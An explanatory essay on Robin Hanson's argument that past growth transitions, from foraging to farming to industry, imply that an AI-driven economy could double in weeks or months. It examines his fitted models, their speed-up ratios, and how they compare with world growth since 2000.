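# Doubling-Time Ratios and Durations of Past Growth Transitions as a Forecast of AI-Era Growth

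## Three growth eras and the argument drawn from them

The human economy has been growing for about two million years. Total output took roughly 250,000 years to double when people lived by hunting and gathering, about 900 years when they farmed, and about 15 years in the industrial era. Since 1998, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued that these numbers form a pattern, and that one more change of the same kind would make the economy double in weeks or months.

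That is far from the usual expectation. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) describes an ordinary forecast in which world growth settles during this century at 2.5 percent a year or less, so the economy takes at least 28 years to double. Hanson thinks human-level machine intelligence is the most likely cause of a new speed-up, but he estimates the size of the speed-up from the historical record rather than from a theory of such machines. His forecast therefore depends on the quality of that record and on the strength of the case for applying it to something new.

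### Doubling times and world product

A growth rate is the increase in a quantity over some period, as a share of its size at the start. An economy that produces 100 units this year and 105 next year has grown by 5 percent. If the rate stays at 5 percent, the year after that adds 5.25 units, because the 5 percent now applies to 105. At this rate, output doubles from 100 to 200 units in a little over 14 years, then takes the same time to reach 400 and the same again to reach 800.

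An economy's doubling time is the time it takes to double in size. If the doubling time stays constant at T years, the economy grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Growth is therefore exponential exactly when the doubling time is constant. For growth that compounds continuously at a rate g, the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g, so an economy growing at 4.6 percent a year doubles about every 15 years.

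Exponential growth is easy to mistake for acceleration because the amount added each year keeps rising even when the growth rate is constant. According to *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), the economy in early prehistory took about a million years to add enough capacity to keep another million people alive at subsistence level. That time had fallen to about two centuries by 5000 BC and is about ninety minutes today. Much of this contrast comes from the size of the present economy. Hanson's argument concerns only the doubling time, which doesn't necessarily shorten as an economy grows.

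The doubling times are for world product, the total output of the world economy. For recent times, economists add up the market value of everything people produce, which came to about $50 trillion a year when Hanson wrote *Economics Of The Singularity* for IEEE Spectrum in 2008. No such accounts exist for the distant past, so estimates of world product before about 1800 rest mainly on estimates of population.

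Population can stand in for total output in earlier eras, roughly because of the mechanism that Thomas Malthus described. When a better tool or crop raised the food supply, more children survived, and population grew until the average person was again living near subsistence. Output per person hardly changed over the long run, so total output rose and fell with the number of people. In *WEEK 2*, a set of course notes, the economic historian DeLong (2026) likewise writes that better technology from 5000 BC to 1500 led to more people and not to better lives. In the last two centuries, incomes have risen much faster than population, so population growth would now miss most of the growth in output.

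Population is still an imperfect stand-in for output. DeLong also notes that people became shorter and sicker when they took up farming, which suggests that living standards did change at least once. This probably weakens the argument only slightly, because even a halving of output per person would remove only one of the era's roughly seven doublings.

### The three eras

Hanson calls a long period with one roughly constant growth rate a growth mode, and he finds three of them in human history.

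| Era | Rough start | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | the last few centuries | 15 years | 4.6% |

These numbers are rounded, and they do not all rest on the same kind of evidence. The foraging figure is calculated from two endpoints. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson writes that the population grew from about 10,000 protohumans to about 4 million modern humans over two million years. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one roughly every 230,000 years. Hanson makes clear that steady growth between the endpoints is an assumption.

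There is more evidence for the farming era. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) puts the world's population at about 5 million 10,000 years ago, 200 million in the year 1, and one billion in 1835. Population therefore doubled about every 1,500 years up to the year 1, then a little over twice by 1835, or about once every 800 years. A doubling time of 900 years is a fair description of the era as a whole, but growth sped up during it, and the estimate depends somewhat on the starting date.

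The industrial figure is for the late twentieth century. Growth has been a little slower since then, with world product doubling between 2000 and 2019 in Roodman's data.

Calling these periods modes is also a claim about which inventions matter. In Hanson's view, fire, writing and computers all changed how people lived without changing the basic growth rate of the era they appeared in. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) suggests that a new mode starts as a new sector growing inside an old economy. Many activities grow faster than the economy around them for a while, but almost all of them slow down once the size of that economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps its pace until it makes up most of the economy, which then grows at roughly that activity's rate.

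Hanson sometimes adds an earlier mode to these three, the growth of animal brains over roughly the last 550 million years. Brain size does not measure economic output, and he treats the comparison as speculative. The core argument depends only on foraging, farming and industry.

### The argument

Hanson does not present his reasoning as a numbered list, but it comes apart into five premises:

1. History consists of a few growth modes, and within each of them world product grew at a roughly constant exponential rate.
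2. Each mode was faster than the last by a large factor, and the factors were similar: about 250 for farming over foraging, and about 60 for industry over farming.
3. Each transition was short by the old mode's clock. It took less time than output had previously needed to double once.
4. Each mode ended after world product had doubled a similar number of times.
5. A further transition, if one happens, would resemble the earlier ones in these respects.

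The conclusion is that the world economy could go, within a few years, from doubling every 15 years to doubling in weeks or months. The arithmetic is short. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks. (Hanson's own forecasts come out somewhat shorter, largely because his preferred model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years at full strength.)

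The forecast's new doubling time depends on the size of the past speed-ups. The number of doublings per mode (premise 4) affects only the date, so a reader who finds that premise far-fetched can drop it and still forecast an economy that doubles in weeks or months, at some unknown time. The estimate of how much warning people would get depends on how short past transitions were.

Premise 1, that growth came in separate modes, is more basic. If growth sped up gradually instead, the factors of 250 and 60 partly reflect where the historian chose to draw the lines. But a model without separate modes can also predict extraordinary growth. Roodman models history as one continuous acceleration, and his fitted model, extended forward, has output going to infinity around 2047. He does not take that literally, but he sees it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries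 suggest.

Premise 5 requires a judgment that the next case belongs with the old ones, which data about the past cannot settle. The premise also holds only if a faster growth mode is possible, and Hanson explicitly leaves open that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits that rule one out. He writes of the whole inference, in the IEEE Spectrum article, that "We would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", but that ignoring the patterns would be foolish too.

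Premises 3 and 4 are about different lengths of time, and people often mix them up. The length of a mode is how long one growth rate lasts. Foraging lasted about two million years, farming lasted several thousand, and industry has lasted a few hundred so far. Measured in doublings, their lengths are much more similar, at about nine, seven and ten.

The length of a transition is how long growth takes to move from the old rate to the new one. Hanson gives a few millennia for the change to farming, when output had been doubling every 250,000 years, and a few centuries for the change to industry, when it had been doubling every 900. (The second figure depends on when one says the transition ended. In his preferred model it was still under way in 2000.)

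Modes have become shorter in calendar time, but that doesn't show how abrupt the transitions between them were. A 300-year era could begin with a transition of ten years or a hundred. When Hanson says that the next transition would be short, he means that growth would take only a few years to reach its new rate once it had begun to speed up. He is not saying that the industrial era has only a few years left, since that claim is about the length of a mode and would need premise 4.

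### Where the argument came from

Hanson first made the argument publicly in a message of a few lines, posted online on 5 June 1998, while he was a health-policy scholar at Berkeley. In that message, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), he wrote that a faster growth mode might arrive by about the middle of the twenty-first century, and that output would then double in anything from a month to four years. A full paper followed in September, using DeLong's newly published estimates of world product back to one million BC.

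By April 2000 Hanson had substantially revised the paper. Announcing the new version, Hanson (2000) expected a doubling time of weeks some time within the next century, and called this "a fantastic and radical prediction, to be sure". In the abstract of the final version, from later that year, the doubling time is down to days, but Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" it. Two years had added almost no data to a record two million years long, so the forecast changed because Hanson had changed his analysis. This is a reason to be cautious about any single figure.

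The argument reached a wider audience in June 2008, when the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum ran Hanson's article in a special issue on the "singularity". Hanson uses that word for any abrupt change to a much faster growth mode, which includes farming and industry. According to the printed opening, he expected a break "more dramatic" than either of those. Hanson says this was bolder than his last draft, which said only that such a break may come and might be just as dramatic. In the same issue, the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay had popularized the term, praised the economics.

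That month, in the blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) also made the argument's method more explicit. He called it an "outside view", a forecast from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. He warned that people overrate detailed reasoning and would find excuses to treat the next transition as an exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated the subject with him at length that autumn, objected to this approach in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the set of past cases that suits it. Hanson groups self-improving AI with farming and industry, while Yudkowsky would sooner group it with the origin of life, which leads to a different forecast. Hanson replied that the projection was only one of many arguments he had offered, and that he had never meant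 it to end the discussion.

Others have mostly treated the work as original but have not relied on it. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found that it was the only model he reviewed with several singularities in the past. Roodman, who prefers continuous acceleration, calls it "sui generis". In his essay for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he credits Hanson as the first to study output, and not just population, over so long a span. Bostrom used the general idea in 2009, remarking that another transition this century could make the world economy several orders of magnitude larger by the century's end. In *Superintelligence* he repeats Hanson's numbers and the resulting forecast of a two-week doubling time, but he does not place much weight on the pattern and thinks there are stronger reasons to take machine intelligence seriously.

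*Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), the notes of an online group that read Bostrom's book, calls Hanson's paper seminal but says there is no agreed explanation of what made the two great transitions so special. A good explanation would also have to show why nothing similar happened at other times in history. Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that although modern growth is far faster than anything before it, continuous acceleration would explain this as well as a new growth mode would.

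Hanson is in a small minority among economists. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, cites long-range projections in which growth continues to slow in most countries, and describes those who expect rates several orders of magnitude higher as outliers. A weaker argument from the same history has been more widely accepted. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* argues that because growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, we should assign some probability to it doing so again. This argument doesn't rely on a ratio between eras or predict a doubling time.

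## How each era's doubling time was estimated

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson got his doubling times by fitting two formulas to the same estimates of world product over two million years. The formulas give similar doubling times for foraging and farming, but for industry one gives 15 years and the other, which he prefers, gives 6.3 years.

The fitted numbers quoted here come from the version Hanson posted online in May 2000. Hanson kept both models in the final December version but changed some of the text.

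### The data

Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world product, nearly all from De Long (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*. De Long multiplied estimates of population by estimates of output per person. He used the economist Angus Maddison's figures for output per person since 1820 and inferred it for earlier years.

De Long estimated output per person in earlier periods from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more output per person. He assumed, in keeping with Malthus's account, that the same relationship held in earlier times. For the year 1, this gives $109 per person (in 1990 dollars), or a world product of $18.5 billion for a population of 170 million.

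Before 1820, the series is therefore based only on population figures and a rule for converting them to output. The choice of rule has little effect on the farming era's estimated doubling time. Between 5000 BC and 1500, world product doubles about every 950 years in De Long's preferred series and about every 1,010 years in another version he published, which holds output per person at $115 until 1500.

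A different adjustment matters more for the industrial era. Maddison's method values past output at recent prices without accounting for the many goods that did not exist then. De Long estimated that about three quarters of the world's spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that nobody could buy in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a step he calls "somewhat arbitrary". Spread over two centuries, the factor adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. This adjustment, which official growth statistics don't make, shortens the doubling time of world product between 1950 and 2000 from nearly 18 years to 15, the usual figure for the industrial era.

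Hanson changed only the prehistoric part of the series. He replaced De Long's three figures from before 10,000 BC, which came from a single 1960 article, with two newer ones, the starting population of 10,000 and half a million people in about 750,000 BC. The second figure implies that the population doubled every 220,000 years before that date and every 250,000 years after it. This fits steady growth well, though three uncertain numbers can't establish it. An earlier draft by Hanson, whose tables the reader Hal Finney quoted in March 2000, still used the old prehistoric figures and put the last foraging doubling time at only about 130,000 years. Its farming and industry results were almost the same as in May.

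### A sum of four exponentials

The simpler model treats world product as the sum of four quantities, each growing at its own constant rate:

W(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + c₃·2^(t/T₃) + c₄·2^(t/T₄)

Each term has a doubling time T and a size c, so there are eight numbers to choose. Hanson chose the values that minimized the squared differences between the logarithms of the model and of the data. With logarithms, a 10 percent miss counts equally in 4000 BC and in 1990. Without them, the fit would depend almost entirely on recent decades, when output was far larger.

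The slowest-growing term is the largest at first. A faster-growing term starts out negligible but eventually makes up most of the total, and the economy then grows at about that term's rate.

| Term | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up on the previous term | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | – | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270 times | 7.5 |
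| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times | more than 6.3 |

The last column compares world product at the end of a term's period with what the earlier terms alone would have produced by then. Hanson's own table also has a row for the growth of animal brains, which he took from fossil evidence and did not fit to the economic data. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together, these rates imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years.

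Hanson gives the model's average error as 1.8 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite, has an average error of 10 percent and reaches infinity in 2004. Some of that difference is expected, because the hyperbola has fewer adjustable parameters. These percentages presumably measure error in the logarithm of world product, because the model tracks world product itself much less closely. For example, De Long's estimates rise by only 13 percent between the years 1 and 600, while a doubling time of 860 years would give 62 percent. Hanson notes that most of the error comes from such fluctuations, which last 500 to 1,500 years and are left out of his model.

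Roodman points out that the formula, taken literally, puts the beginnings of every later economic revolution in our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to notice. In the year 1, the 15-year term would have been worth less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a dollar. It is better to read the terms as a description of the curve's shape than as actual sectors of the ancient economy.

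The term that doubles every 58 years dominates from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson found it hard to interpret and thought it served only to slow the transition down. In a plain sum of exponential terms, one that doubles every 15 years takes over within about a century from one that doubles every 860 years. The actual speed-up took much longer. In De Long's series, world product was doubling about every 260 years between 1500 and 1700, every 120 years in the eighteenth century, every 31 years in the second half of the nineteenth and every 15 years in the second half of the twentieth. A sum can match such a gradual change only with an extra term in the middle, and Hanson reports that the fit is visibly much worse with three terms.

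### Three modes and an adjustable transition

Hanson's second model drops the extra term and makes the sharpness of each transition adjustable. It joins an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, combination:

C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a is the CES power. What it does is easiest to see from the growth rate of the combination, which follows from differentiating its logarithm. If the old mode grows at rate g_x and the new one at g_y, then

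growth of C = (x^a·g_x + y^a·g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

This is an average of the two rates with weights x^a and y^a. When a = 1, C is simply x + y, and each mode's rate counts in proportion to its size. When a is very large, nearly all the weight goes to the bigger mode, so growth jumps to the new rate almost as soon as y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, x^a and y^a are both close to 1 unless the sizes are extremely far apart. The weights then stay near one half each for a very long time, and growth moves very slowly from one rate to the other. (Hanson writes that at a = 0 the formula becomes the product x·y, so that the growth rates add. In the limit they actually average. Both readings give an infinitely slow transition.)

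If the new mode is a tenth the size of the old one, its growth rate gets 9 percent of the weight in a plain sum. The weight is 0.4 percent with a = 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the change to farming, and 45 percent with a = 0.094, his estimate for the change to industry.

To join three modes, Hanson combines foraging with farming and then combines the result with industry. His best fit is this:

| Mode | Doubling time | Overtakes the previous mode | Speed-up on the previous mode | Doublings of world product | CES power |
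|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The average error is 1.7 percent. The model again has eight adjustable numbers (three sizes, three doubling times and two powers). Its total squared error is 8.5 percent smaller than the four-term sum's, an improvement Hanson acknowledges is modest.

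He also interprets the two powers economically. A power above 1 suggests that the new way of making a living replaces the old one, which fits the fact that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. A power below 1 suggests that the two help each other, as when better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

The 6.3-year doubling time results from the very low power. At full strength, the fitted industrial mode grows by about 11 percent a year and the farming mode by less than 0.1 percent. The two modes become equal in size in 2020, so growth that year is halfway between their rates, at about 5.5 percent. In 2000 industry has 45 percent of the weight, which gives growth of 5 percent and a doubling time of 14 years. In 1975 it has 39 percent, and the doubling time is 16 years. The model therefore matches the observed doubling time of 15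 years, but in the model this is one stage of an acceleration that is less than half finished.

The 6.3-year doubling time is an extrapolation from how fast growth sped up before 2000, and world product has never doubled that fast. The figure holds only if growth keeps speeding up along the path the formula gives. Finney doubted this when he read the draft and thought 15 or 58 years more reasonable. He was also puzzled that agriculture should still outweigh industry until 2019, the crossover date in that draft. Hanson answers in the May text that much of the economy outside farming must still belong to the "old" mode.

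That answer is only partly satisfactory, because the two quantities in the formula do not behave like parts of an economy. In 1900 the fitted industrial mode is about two millionths the size of the farming one, yet it has more than a fifth of the weight in the growth rate. In 2020, when the two are equal, the formula gives a world product about 1,600 times as large as either of them. It is hard to say what measurement would show whether the crossover had happened.

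Hanson looked for outside evidence. If a new mode starts as something small that already grows at the new rate, then some activity should have been doubling every 6 to 15 years long before the world economy did. He found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years, and important discoveries every 20. He suggests that science might be the source of industrial growth, but calls the coincidence weak evidence. It supports the specific figure of 6.3 years even less, since none of the measures he cites grew that fast.

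### A test on data up to 1900

Hanson checked both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. World product in his series rose 37-fold over that century. The sum-of-exponentials model predicted a 35-fold rise, about 5 percent too low, and the CES model predicted a 22-fold rise, about 40 percent too low.

The CES model was wrong mainly about timing. Using only data up to 1900, it estimated that industry would overtake farming in about 2060, compared with 2020 when fitted to all the data. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time was almost the same in both cases, 6.4 years with the earlier data and 6.3 with all of it. Hanson concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

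The sum model's result is impressive. World product was doubling every 26 years in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, so the model had to project a much faster rate than any yet in the data, using only the four dates De Long gives from 1800 to 1900 inclusive. However, Hanson already knew about the twentieth century when he decided to use four terms, and somebody working in 1900 might have stopped at three. De Long's allowance for new goods also made the test easier. It doubles output once in each century after 1800, so a model that had captured its effect before 1900 could continue it. Without the allowance, the twentieth-century rise is only 19-fold.

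The agreement between the CES model's doubling times of 6.4 and 6.3 years shows that the estimate is stable, but does not show that it is right. Both imply a growth rate that the world had not reached by 1900 or by 2000.

### World growth since 2000

The years since 2000 provide a better test, because Hanson could not have known about them. Run forward from his published numbers, the CES model projects that growth rises from 5 percent a year in 2000 to 5.7 percent in 2026, when world product reaches four times its 2000 level. The sum model projects that growth stays close to 4.6 percent, which brings world product to a little over three times its 2000 level.

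Actual growth was slower. Compounding the yearly growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), listed in DBnomics' *World* (2022), gives a doubling of world output between 2000 and 2019. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) reports that output fell by 2.7 percent in 2020, rose by 6.7 percent in 2021 and then grew by 3.3 to 3.8 percent a year through 2024. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are 3.5 percent for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026. Together, these rates imply that world output in 2026 will be about 2.5 times its 2000 level.

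| | Rise in world product, 2000 to 2026 | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES model | 4.0-fold | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Sum of exponentials | 3.3-fold | 4.6% | 15 years |
| IMF figures | 2.5-fold | 3.5% | 20 years |
| IMF figures plus De Long's allowance for new goods | 3.0-fold | 4.3% | 17 years |

The IMF figures use purchasing power parities, which correct for the fact that the same goods cost less in poorer countries. Our World in Data reproduces the World Bank's explanation of why such figures are a better guide to how much economies produce. They also suit a comparison with Hanson's models, because De Long's series uses purchasing power parities too. Market exchange rates show slower growth because they give less weight to fast-growing countries such as China and India. World Bank totals at market rates, reproduced in Statistics Times' *Gross World Product*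 (2024), rise from $48.4 trillion in 2000 to $89.7 trillion in 2022. Extending them with the IMF's market-rate growth figures gives a 2026 total about 2.1 times the 2000 level. The World Bank forecasts growth of 2.5 percent this year, the weakest outside a recession in nearly 20 years, according to Lichtenberg's *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (2026).

The last row of the table is the fairest comparison because Hanson fitted his models to a series that adds 0.7 percentage points of annual growth for new goods, and official statistics include no such adjustment. If new goods have kept adding as much as De Long assumed, world product has roughly tripled since 2000. The sum model is then only about 10 percent too high, while the CES model is still about 35 percent too high. Nobody has shown that the allowance should be the same after 2000 as before, but leaving it out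 would make a change in method look like a slowdown.

The slowdown in growth is a more serious problem for the CES model than the level of growth. The 6.3-year doubling time requires growth to keep speeding up. According to the IMF, growth averaged 4.4 percent a year from 2001 to 2007 and 3.3 percent from 2008 to 2017, and it has stayed near 3.3 percent since the rebound from the pandemic. The IMF expects 3.1 percent in 2031. Adding a constant allowance for new goods would raise all of these rates equally, so the slowdown would remain. The two big recessions do not explain much of it either, since growth exceeded 5 percent after each one.

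Twenty-six years is a short time to test Hanson's model, which covers two million years. His curves missed fluctuations that lasted for centuries in the farming era, and the recent shortfall could be another one. A period of weak growth would not show that the industrial mode cannot grow faster. But the case for a 6.3-year doubling time depended on growth continuing to accelerate, which it has not done so far.

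The CES model fits the past slightly better than the sum does, with an 8.5 percent smaller squared error. That is a weak reason to prefer it, because its forecasts have now been worse twice, too low for the twentieth century and too high for the years since. For the industrial era's doubling time, the observed 15 to 20 years is safer than the fitted 6.3 years. Using the observed range reduces the speed-up over farming from about 140 times to between 45 and 60 times.

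## The speed-up from era to era and the forecast it gives

Hanson's two models describe the past about equally well, even though one has industry doubling every 15 years and the other every 6.3. The choice between them matters much more for his forecast, because he uses industry's doubling time both as the starting point for the next transition and to calculate the size of the last speed-up.

The speed-up ratio is the doubling time of the old growth mode divided by that of the new one. If an economy used to double every 100 years and now doubles every 10, the ratio is 10. Hanson assumes the next ratio will be like the earlier ones, so he divides industry's doubling time by each earlier ratio.

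### The ratios so far

In the CES model, the doubling time fell by a factor of 246 (224,000 / 909) in the change to farming and 144 (909 / 6.3) in the change to industry. The observed doubling times give nearly the same factor for farming, but only 60 for industry.

| Transition | CES model | Sum of four exponentials | Observed doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains to foraging | 152 | 148 | 136 |
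| Foraging to farming | 246 | 267 | about 250 |
| Farming to industry | 144 | 57 | 60 |

The sum of exponentials gets to 57 in two steps, 15-fold and then about 4-fold, because its 58-year term comes between farming and industry.

Hanson reports each ratio as a number of doublings, its base-2 logarithm. The three CES ratios are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 on this scale, and they look almost equal partly because a logarithmic scale compresses differences. A gap of 0.7 doublings means that one ratio is about 1.7 times the other. With the observed doubling times, the speed-ups for farming and industry differ by two doublings, so one was four times as large as the other.

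The claim that past speed-ups were similar is therefore much stronger for the fitted numbers than for the observed ones. It still has some meaning for the observed numbers, because a 60-fold change is clearly much larger than the rough doubling in the speed of population growth during the farming era.

### Brain growth as an earlier mode

Three growth modes give only two ratios. Hanson got a third by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before foraging. He reasoned that an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, so brain growth was arguably the most important process before humans existed.

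The 34-million-year doubling time is for the largest brain of any animal living at the time. It combines two fossil trends, in which relative brain size doubled every 50 million years and body mass every 70 million. Relative brain size is brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, so brain volume doubled 1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) times per million years, or once every 34 million years.

Dividing 34 million by 224,000 gives 152, close to the other ratios. But the first number is a doubling time for brain size in whichever species held the record, and the second is for the whole human population. Hanson acknowledges that brain size "isn't directly comparable". It is also unclear which biological trend to use. Body mass would give a ratio of about 310, and relative brain size about 220. The total mass of all animals would be a closer counterpart to world product, but it may not have grown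 at a similar rate to any of these.

Hanson's abstract in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), posted on 22 March, listed only hunting, farming and industry, and already forecast a doubling time of weeks. The abstract he posted three weeks later added brains. Leaving brains out hardly changes the forecast, because their ratio lies between the other two in the CES model. Including them mainly makes the forecast appear to rest on three agreeing observations rather than two.

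Eight years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson suggested an even earlier era, in which the universe grew from shortly after the big bang until the first animals appeared. He called this very speculative. It has even less to do with economic output, and the forecast is easier to defend without it.

### From the ratios to a doubling time

Hanson treats the size of each speed-up as a random draw from a distribution that stays the same over time. Each past ratio is then a sample of what the next one might be. In the CES model the starting point is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks:

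- 329 weeks / 246 = 1.3 weeks (foraging to farming)
- 329 weeks / 152 = 2.2 weeks (brains to foraging; Hanson prints 2.1, presumably because of rounding)
- 329 weeks / 144 = 2.3 weeks (farming to industry)

Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The sum of four exponentials gives a much less precise forecast. Its four ratios, applied to a doubling time of 15 years, give new doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The shortest is around three weeks, and the longest is roughly 70 times the shortest.

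The model gives values of one and four years only because it counts the 58-year term as a mode. Hanson suspected that this term is just part of the transition to industry. If so, the last two speed-ups merge into a single 57-fold speed-up, and dividing 15 years by 57 gives about three months. The sum model then agrees with the observed doubling times, which also give three weeks with one ratio and three months with the other.

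| Basis | Industry's doubling time | Next doubling time, using the speed-up to farming | Next doubling time, using the speed-up to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES model | 6.3 years | 1.3 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Sum model, with the 58-year term treated as transition | 15 years | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Observed, late twentieth century | 15 years | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Observed, since 2000 | 20 years | 4 weeks | 5 months |

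The last column varies so much because industry's doubling time enters the calculation twice. If industry doubles every T years and farming every 900, the speed-up ratio is 900 / T. Dividing T by that ratio gives

next doubling time = T² / 900

Lowering T from 15 years to 6.3, a factor of 2.4, shortens the forecast by a factor of 5.7. The precision that impressed Hanson therefore depends heavily on a growth rate the world economy has never reached. With the observed 15 to 20 years, the same pattern gives a range of three weeks to five months. That range doesn't account for errors in the historical data or for the limited evidence that two ratios provide.

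The method can also be tried one era earlier. A forecaster who knew the doubling times of foraging and farming, and nothing later, would have had one ratio, 246. Dividing 909 years by 246 gives 3.7 years as the doubling time of the next mode. World product has in fact doubled about every 15 years, so the forecast would have been four times too fast. Still, a forecaster who expected the farming rate to last forever would eventually have been wrong by a factor of 60. (That forecaster would also have been right for several thousand years first, which is a reminder that the ratio contains no information about dates.)

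### How the published forecast moved

Hanson's June 1998 range of one month to four years seems to come from the sum-of-exponentials model. He wrote that the current mode was doubling every 15 years and had lasted about a century, which fits the later version of that model, where the 15-year term takes over in 1903. The model also gives four years if the next speed-up is only as large as its last one.

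That same month, Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, published a forecast based on a model of the supply of and demand for investment, rather than on ratios between eras. In this model, growth becomes very fast only when even the worst project that anyone invests in pays a very high return. Hanson estimated that the share of the world's capital used to make more capital, adjusted for benefits to people other than the investor, had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995. On trend, it would approach 100 percent, where very fast growth becomes possible, around 2150.

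He doubted that any single technology could bring this about much sooner. If one input becomes cheap, others become bottlenecks, as when computers get cheaper but the people who know how to apply them still take years to train. In his message about growth modes, by contrast, he suggested a transition within about 50 years. Hanson published these two quite different forecasts at once, and the one based on economic theory was more cautious.

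The forecast doubling time fell to weeks in 2000 because of the CES model. That model has no 58-year term, which removes the forecasts of one and four years. It also lowers industry's doubling time to 6.3 years, which shortens the remaining forecasts. In May of that year, Hanson concluded that the world "will likely see" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time "perhaps as short as two weeks".

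By the end of the year, the abstract gave the doubling time in days. This was only a slightly bolder claim about speed, since the later paper's conclusion, quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*, gives a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". Hanson had also become more careful about whether the change would happen, and the same sentence now says only that the world "could see" it.

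In the 2008 version, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, and that an economy now doubling in about 15 years would then double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, so the printed range is about three times too short at both ends.

The range fits a starting point of 6.3 years much better, since the same ratios then give nine days and five and a half weeks. It most likely came from the CES model, while the rest of the passage used observed figures. The two are inconsistent because the ratio of 60 assumes that industry doubles every 15 years. If industry's doubling time were 6.3 years, the ratio would be 144.

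Bostrom avoids this problem in *Superintelligence* by taking all the doubling times for his two-week forecast from the CES model. He also notes that the world economy is not yet doubling every 6.3 years, which the IEEE Spectrum article omits when it gives its range.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains that can do human jobs. Comparing past eras, he expects a doubling time of less than a month. He also estimates a doubling time of a few weeks for the em economy, based partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in new equipment. In a talk on the book, he says the straightforward projection is a doubling time of roughly a month, lasting for a year or two.

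The factory estimate matters because it is based on what machines can do rather than on the historical ratios, so one can judge it without believing in growth modes. Others have reached similar speeds in this way. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, for example, suggests that the amount of physical labour could ultimately double in days or weeks.

By 2023 Hanson described a future economy that doubles every few months or faster, compared with every 15 years now. This is slower than the roughly two weeks his preferred model gave in 2000, and closer to what the observed doubling times imply.

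### What doubling in weeks or months would mean

"Weeks or months" sounds like a fairly narrow range, but growth compounds, so the difference after a single year is enormous.

| Doubling time | Size of the economy after one year |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.05 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times |
| 1 month | 4,096 times |
| 3 weeks | about 170,000 times |
| 2 weeks | about 70 million times |

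An economy that doubles every three months grows by about 0.8 percent a day, roughly as much as the world economy now grows in a quarter. With monthly doubling, it grows by 2.3 percent a day. Bostrom calculates that the world will be about 34 times richer by 2100 if growth continues at the pace of the past fifty years. Monthly doubling would produce the same increase in about five months, and doubling every three months would take about 15 months.

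If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would grow by as large a factor in one year as it did in the previous two million. A year would contain 26 doublings, and Hanson also counts 26 in the economy's history so far: nine in the foraging era, seven under farming and ten under industry.

When the economist Arnold Kling quoted Hanson's forecast on Econlib (2008), a reader asked how the world's population could start spending twice as much within a month. Kling replied that doubling means producing twice as much real output, which would require absurdly fast productivity gains by present standards. Coefficient Giving points out that output can double if people make twice as many things or make the same number of things twice as valuable.

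The number of buyers also grows in Hanson's em economy, though the reader's question assumes it stays about the same. Factories can make workers as fast as they make other equipment, so most of the growth comes from adding workers and machines, and the typical em earns little more than it costs to run. An economy 4,096 times as large could therefore have thousands of times as many inhabitants without a comparable rise in income per inhabitant, which would make it more like the farming era than the industrial era.

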